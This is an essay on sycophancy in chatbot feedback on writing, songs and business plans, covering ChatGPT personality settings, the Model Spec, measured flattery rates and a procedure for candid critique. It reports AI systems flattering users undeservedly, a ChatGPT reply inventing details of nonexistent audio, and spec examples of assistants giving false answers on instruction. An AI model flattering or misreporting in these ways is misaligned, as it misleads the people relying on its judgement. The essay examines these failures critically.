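OpenAI's help page states that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". But the company describes the Candid setting as giving clear warnings about "risks, gaps, and trade-offs", and recommends it for drafts, among other things. A reply that mentions a gap in a draft gives a different verdict from one that leaves it out. *Shaping your agent's personality*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says that similar instructions help control a model's "decision-making style", which also goes beyond tone.

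The help page gives sample replies for each setting. The table shows the openings of some replies to two questions, one from a person whose message has gone unanswered for an hour and one about a raccoon.

| Setting | "Am I overthinking this?" | "Could I teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket?" |
|---|---|---|
| Default | "It's totally normal to start spiraling a bit" | "Technically… maybe" |
| Friendly | "Probably." | "You could try" |
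| Candid | "Probably, yeah" | "Short answer: not really" |
| Efficient | "You are assuming intent from silence." | "Possible but limited." |

Only the Default reply reassures the person instead of answering the first question. The replies about the raccoon all say it won't play proper tennis, but Default's first few words are more hopeful than Candid's. If the same happened with a manuscript, both settings might point out the slow opening, but Candid might start with it while Default mentioned it in the fourth paragraph. OpenAI picked these examples, so they can't show how the settings usually affect feedback on someone's work.

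None of the settings is as harsh as its name might suggest. Candid combines bluntness with encouragement, and OpenAI says that Cynical should be irreverent but "not hostile". A writer who turns on Cynical may get jokes about her family history but no advice to move it later in the chapter.

In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a journalist who tried the settings for a weekend found that they changed ChatGPT's style immediately. The trial did not test accuracy. The earlier experiments with written instructions suggest that a setting could also change ChatGPT's verdict, but if Candid gave a draft a lower score than Friendly did, that wouldn't show which score was right. Researchers could check the settings' accuracy by giving each one the same drafts, some sound and some flawed.

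According to OpenAI, a saved memory in ChatGPT can also weaken or override the style of the chosen personality if the two conflict. The novelist might select Friendly and still get severe feedback because ChatGPT saved a note months ago that she hates reassurance.

### What the written rules allow

OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, covered feedback on people's work before the April failure. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already asked for a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise" in an earlier revision, and the wording remains in the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025).

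The document includes examples of good and bad replies. In one, a user asks for an opinion of a "haiku" about eating a McRib and a McFlurry in a hotel room. The bad reply only praises its vivid details. The good reply praises them too, but also suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. It also calls the poem "unique and evocative", which a strict reader might consider more praise than it deserves. In another example, the user thinks a definition is "kind of bad". One bad reply calls it great and another vaguely agrees that it's bad, so OpenAI counts pointless criticism as a failure too.

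OpenAI gives each of ChatGPT's rules a level, which determines who can override it. The rules against sycophancy and lying are at the user level, so a user can override them with an explicit instruction. A user can't override the honesty rule just by implying that they want to. In one example, a user asks for fake government statistics for a satirical article, and the assistant is right to invent some.

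That distinction matters for a request to "be brutal". The rule against sycophancy doesn't forbid a harsh tone, so the assistant can be as curt as the novelist likes. But inventing a fault would still break the rules, because she hasn't explicitly asked it to lie. The man who wants to be told he's no good is a harder case. If he says "tell me I have no talent, whether or not you believe it", he has explicitly asked for a falsehood, and the honesty rule alone wouldn't prevent the assistant from supplying it, though OpenAI's separate rules on self-harm and mental health might.

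Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the honesty rule too, and their instructions rank above the user's. In another example, a company has told the assistant to hide which model it uses, and a user tells it to ignore that instruction. The assistant still gives a false answer, which OpenAI marks as correct. A writing app's developer could presumably tell the assistant to praise everything in the same way, and a novelist who asked for honesty might not get it. OpenAI warns, though, that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

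Users and companies can't override OpenAI's highest-level rules, called root rules. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages language likely to increase isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Under these rules, the lonely writer could ask for flattery about his story, but he couldn't get the chatbot to encourage him to avoid his sister. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and clarified parts of them in August 2026. It has also introduced software that predicts whether a user is under 18. If it works, ChatGPT may detect that the 14-year-old songwriter asking for harsh criticism is a minor.

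Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining values and the reasons for them. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that the document gives advice on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. Under the constitution, Claude should be frank, which leaves room for a blunt reply to someone who wants one. Claude should also care about users' long-term wellbeing, which gives it a reason to be more careful with the man who hasn't slept for three days, and could also justify telling the novelist about her slow opening before she sends the chapter to an agent.

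Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026), Guo and Wolfe presented tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules, and wrote that the company was still working to make its systems follow those rules more closely.

### How sycophantic are the models in 2026?

Anthropic has measured sycophancy in people's real conversations with Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quoted in May 2026, describes using an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and praised people's ideas only as much as they deserved. The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations about personal guidance. The rate was 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

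Anthropic was testing its own product, and the conversations weren't about manuscripts. But the high rates were for subjects without clear right answers, where Vennemeyer and colleagues also found much more excessive praise. The 9% average may therefore understate the problem for someone who wants an opinion of a poem.

In the independent *FIGS* tests, current models with ordinary prompts were often sycophantic but seldom cold, which doesn't support the idea that assistants have generally become contrarian. A user can still find a chatbot preachy or curt even when it gives their work all the credit it deserves. Better wording can fix that tone but not undeserved praise, so the two problems need different remedies.

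These results also can't show how much sycophancy has fallen since April 2025, if it has fallen at all. Anthropic's classifier, the tests of excessive praise and *FIGS* all measured different things, and none compared the April update with a model from late 2026 on the same conversations.

### What companies gain from pleasing people

A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep its customers happy, and the quick return of GPT-4o shows that paying users can influence which model they get. The Decoder reports an argument that the pressure to please users will continue after any single correction, because a chatbot that challenges its users may lose them, as a social media site might.

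Accuracy has commercial value too. OpenAI released o3-pro to its Pro and Team subscribers in June 2025. The company acknowledged that the model was slow and recommended it for questions where reliability mattered more than speed. Expert reviewers had preferred it to the standard o3 for business and writing help, among other tasks, and rated it higher for accuracy.

Embarrassment can also outweigh good ratings. OpenAI withdrew the April update even though its test users had liked it. Legal and political pressure may have a similar effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the episode among matters that may need further scrutiny or oversight, and companies already face lawsuits over deaths.

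Companies feel these pressures most when a chatbot fails in an extreme way. A chatbot that praises excrement on a stick will make its maker look ridiculous, and one that encourages a suicidal person may get the company sued. But if a chatbot tells the novelist that four slow pages are gripping, she will probably give it a thumbs-up and renew her subscription. The agent who rejects her may not explain why, so she has no reason to blame the chatbot, and the company never learns that the praise was wrong.

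## How can an assistant give candid feedback with the least harm?

The novelist has until Friday to fix her opening, so a frank reply on Wednesday could save her from an unexplained rejection. For that to work, the assistant has to identify the right problem, and she has to be willing to read the whole reply.

Writing tutors have plenty of practice at this. In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten tutors from American writing centres, where university students bring drafts for advice, and built an AI feedback tool, Writor, around their methods. The procedure below draws on those methods and on the experiments described earlier, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

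1. Learn what the work is for and how finished it is. An early draft may need advice on structure, and a final one only on commas. Five of the ten tutors described working out with the student what a session should achieve. If the user's message already makes this clear, the assistant should skip the question.
2. Choose a standard of comparison and name it. The same chapter can be good for a first attempt and not good enough for an agent. A fixed standard may also make criticism less discouraging, as Fong's review suggested.
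3. Give the overall verdict in the first sentence or two. The case for this is common sense, not an experiment. Someone who must get through three paragraphs of compliments to learn that a chapter isn't ready may stop reading too soon.
4. Describe the largest problem first, since models often miss it, and quote the passage where it appears. A quotation lets the writer check that the assistant has read the page correctly. Smaller problems can wait. Writor starts with no more than five criticisms, to avoid overwhelming people.
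5. Praise only what is specific and true. One instructor liked that Writor pointed out what was good about a passage, because students could then do it again. If nothing needs fixing, the assistant should say so. Rashkin and colleagues' human readers were more likely than the models to say that a story had no problems.
6. Say how sure the assistant is, and why. It can be certain that a character first speaks on page five, but not that an agent will mind.
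7. End with a revision that the person can make, since Stahl and colleagues found that useful suggestions did most to make feedback seem constructive. The assistant needn't write the new version. One tutor never gave students more than four consecutive words, because they tended to seize on any sentence they heard.

### Three replies to the same chapter

Suppose the novelist's chapter begins, "The mill had belonged to the Hallorans since 1871." The sisters, Ruth and Nell, appear on page five, arguing over the keys to the mill. The novelist writes, "Be brutal. It goes to an agent on Friday." A flattering chatbot might reply:

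> Your opening is rich and atmospheric! Your voice is extraordinary, and the family history gives the book depth. Any agent would be lucky to have it. It's ready to send today!

An abusive one might reply:

> Nobody will get past page one. The prose is dead and the characters are worse. You've had years to learn how to do this, and an agent shouldn't have to read it.

And a candid one:

> This isn't ready for an agent yet, but I think you could get it there by Friday. The main problem is that the story starts on page five. The first four pages, from "The mill had belonged to the Hallorans since 1871" onwards, are family history, and they give an agent no reason to care who owned the mill. The argument over the keys is the best thing here. Ruth answers questions that Nell hasn't finished asking, so they sound like sisters before you tell us they are. I'm sure about where the sisters appear,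 but less sure that you should cut the history, because some readers like a slow opening and I haven't seen the rest of the book. You could try starting with the argument and keeping only the facts about the mill that a reader needs to follow it, then showing both openings to someone who hasn't read either.

"Send it today!" and "Spare the agent" both tell the novelist what to do on Friday, but neither gives her a reason she can use. The candid reply's first line judges her draft by what an agent would expect. It also reassures her honestly, because moving four pages takes an afternoon. Saying "by Friday" would be flattery if the whole plot didn't work.

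She can't check the flattering reply's claim that the family history is deep or the abusive reply's claim that the prose is dead, because neither reply cites anything in the text. The candid reply quotes a line and gives a page number, so she can check it. If the sisters actually appear on page two, she will know at once to distrust the advice.

"Your voice is extraordinary" could be said of any novel. "The characters are worse" is false, and if she believed it, she might cut the argument, which is the best part of the chapter. The candid praise helps her see what to keep when she revises.

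Only in the candid reply does the assistant admit doubt and specify what it is unsure about. That reply also ends with a reversible change for her to try, while the flattering reply gives her nothing to do and the abusive one leaves her no option but to give up.

She asked for brutality, and she may find the candid reply too polite. The assistant could give the same verdict more coldly: "This isn't ready. The story starts on page five. Open with the argument, which is good, and cut whatever it doesn't need."

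Eight of the ten tutors gave students a reader's reaction to their work, and Writor imitates this with phrases such as "As a reader, I feel". A human tutor who says this is reporting an experience, but a chatbot is better placed to predict what a reader might feel, so it should word its comment as a prediction. The candid reply therefore doesn't claim that the chatbot was bored.

### A song and a business plan

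With a song, an assistant may have to start by admitting that it can't do what the user asked:

> I can't hear this recording reliably, so I'll judge only the lyrics you pasted. The verses describe one particular night, down to the broken car heater, but "forever in my heart" could be the chorus of many songs. You could put something from that night into the chorus, and ask someone to listen to the tune, the singing and the mix.

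If a chatbot claims to hear the song, the songwriter can test that claim by asking how long the recording lasts and when the singing starts. The ChatGPT reply that described 43 seconds of nonexistent audio would have failed this test.

An assistant can sometimes be certain that a business plan contains a mistake. Suppose a founder wants to sell boxes of craft supplies for $30. The contents cost $18, so the forecast shows a profit of $12 a box. But the forecast leaves out delivery, which the plan elsewhere puts at $14, so the founder would lose $2 on each box.

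profit per box = $30 − $18 − $14 = −$2

> As written, this plan loses $2 on every box. Page 3 puts delivery at $14, but the forecast on page 7 omits it, so selling 1,000 boxes a month would lose $2,000 instead of making $12,000. To keep your $12 profit, you'd have to charge $44 or cut costs by $14 a box. I'd find out whether either is possible before spending anything else.

This reply contains no praise because, even if the founder has designed a lovely box, praising it here could make a fatal error look like one point among several.

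### How experts rated balanced feedback

Liu and colleagues asked 30 people, mostly writing instructors or tutors and a few AI researchers, to try Writor, an AI feedback tool. On a scale of 1 to 5, the participants rated its balance of praise and criticism at 3.84 on average, the highest score for any quality of its feedback. They rated its specificity lowest, and its overall helpfulness at 3.00, or "somewhat helpful". They thought its feedback was better than other AI tools' feedback but worse than feedback from instructors and writing centre tutors.

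The ratings modestly support mixing praise with criticism. The study had no control group, and it didn't measure whether anyone's writing improved. Of the 30 participants, 22 tried the tool on a sample essay or cover letter from the researchers, so they had no personal pride in the writing it critiqued. The ratings show what professionals approve of, which may differ from what helps an anxious writer.

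The ratings also don't justify a fixed ratio of praise to criticism. One tutor complained that ChatGPT always found something to change, even when a draft no longer needed changes. A chatbot that always had to find three things to praise would mislead people in the same way.

In interviews, two participants found some of Writor's comments too general and three found some too specific. One tutor had both complaints, and said that highlighting a sentence created pressure to change it. An assistant that quotes a passage should therefore make clear when changing it is optional.

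### When someone wants real hostility

Some people will want a chatbot to be hostile, not just cold. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai and colleagues propose that designers of hostile chatbots attend to consent, context and framing.

For their consent to count, users should opt in, know what to expect, control how hostile the chatbot is, and be able to stop at any moment. Cai and colleagues distinguish attacks on people's ideas from attacks on their behaviour, appearance or character, and someone who agrees to have their ideas attacked hasn't agreed to insults about their identity. By that rule, the novelist who said "be brutal" agreed to harsh criticism of her four slow pages, but not to "You've had years to learn how to do this."

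Context matters because hostility that helps someone one day may hurt them on another. Cai and colleagues warn that automatic methods can misjudge a person's state, so they recommend asking people whether they feel ready. Framing means giving the hostility a purpose or a story, as when the chatbot plays a merciless literary agent so that the novelist can practise for a real one. Cai and colleagues also suggest talking the experience over afterwards, and they want designers to try their own hostile systems before anyone else does.

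These arguments are about design and don't show that hostility helps. Cai and colleagues write that their two-hour workshop was too speculative to support firm conclusions about effects.

They also asked GPT-4 to criticise a draft of their paper as antagonistically as possible. The criticisms were that they hadn't taken the ethics seriously enough and had little evidence of any benefit. They felt defensive at first, then revised the paper. The criticism seems to have been useful, but a request for polite criticism might have produced the same two points.

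### What users can do

People can also get franker feedback by changing how they ask for it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, which varied in certainty and in whether they began with "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each replied to all 440 messages, and two AI judges scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

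Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. The UK AI Security Institute's web summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, puts the gap between questions and statements at 24 percentage points, which would be about 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. Saying "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than saying "I believe", which produced more than a plain statement. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. But these were single messages written for an experiment, on subjects such as hobbies and health, and none asked for feedback on a piece of work.

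Phrasing a request as a question does little to get candid feedback if the user has already revealed the answer they want. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models for yes-or-no answers about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better choice raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the models. Sounding unsure didn't reduce agreement either. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 models, although some models may have taken "maybe" to ask only whether Luna was a reasonable choice.

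For someone with a draft, these results and the earlier ones suggest the following:

- Ask an open question and leave your own opinion out. "Where might an agent stop reading, and why?" is better than "I think the opening finally works."
- Don't say who wrote it, because models often praise work more when the user claims it. Research cited in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also found more sycophancy towards opinions in the first person than in the third. There's no need to invent another author, but a new conversation with memory switched off gives less away.
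- Drop the chumminess. In one experiment in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, a model agreed with users 93% of the time when the prompt cast it as a casual friend, 5% with a neutral prompt, and 2% when the prompt cast it as an expert giving an honest assessment. The model mostly stopped taking sides, though, so this shows less flattery, not better judgement.
- Compare two drafts blind. Call them A and B, don't say which is newer, and ask again in a new conversation with the order reversed. A chatbot that chose at random would pick the same draft both times in half of such tests. It would pick the same one six times out of six only once in 32 tries.
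- Ask for the evidence, not "Are you sure?" According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that this question makes models change their answers and lowers their accuracy. "Which lines made you say that?" gives the writer something to check.
- Ask a human reader about whatever matters most. A friend may fib about whether a chapter is good, but will find it easier to say on which page they put it down.

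The blind test hides which draft the writer prefers, which removes one reason to distrust the chatbot's choice. The chatbot may still have poor taste, even if it picks draft B every time.

### Hard cases

The procedure sometimes needs adjusting for who is asking or when they ask. None of the studies above tested the four cases below, so the advice on them is based on reasoning, not evidence.

Suppose a man sends an assistant his manuscript and writes, "Tear it apart. I haven't slept since Tuesday and this book is all I've got left." He might be exaggerating before a deadline, or he might be in real distress, so the assistant should gently ask how he is before giving feedback. If he says he is thinking about suicide, it should help him reach emergency help or someone he trusts. It still shouldn't call the manuscript brilliant to comfort him, because he might send it out the next morning and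 face rejections after the comfort has worn off. If he insists on an answer, the assistant can give a short, true one, such as "It needs more work, and it can wait until you've slept."

The 14-year-old songwriter needs a narrower reply that names one problem, suggests one thing to try and shows no contempt. The assistant can judge the song as an early attempt if it says it is doing so. If she asks whether the song is ready for a record company, it should judge the song by a record company's standard instead. It can combine high expectations with reassurance, as the teachers in Yeager and colleagues' study did, but it should support the reassurance with something from her work, such as a second verse that already does what the chorus doesn't. If the chorus is weak, the assistant should tell her, because she is still learning what a good one sounds like.

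The lonely writer pastes in the same ending for the tenth time. Suppose the chatbot has a 20% chance of approving of a bad ending each time, and that its replies are independent. The chance that he gets at least one approval in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

He may well remember the approval and forget the nine refusals. The assistant should therefore keep its verdict and shorten its reply: "The ending hasn't changed, so my view hasn't either. Nothing earlier in the story prepares for it." It should be open to changing that verdict if he offers a new draft or a good argument, but not because he is disappointed. Repeated requests without new work can be a sign of harmful reliance, so the assistant might also ask what he hopes to hear, or suggest that he show the story to his sister.

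Finally, suppose the novelist sent her chapter on Friday without changing it, and asks on Saturday whether it was good enough. She can't fix it this weekend, so a list of faults would probably only make the wait worse. The assistant can ask whether she wants notes now or after the agent replies. If she wants the answer now, it should tell her that the dialogue is strong, the opening is slow, and the agent may still like it. Telling her that the opening was perfect would comfort her for a few weeks, but she might then send the same four pages to the next agent.

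The founder's case is more urgent. If he has already sent his plan to an investor, the assistant should tell him about the missing delivery cost immediately, because he can still correct the forecast before anyone invests.
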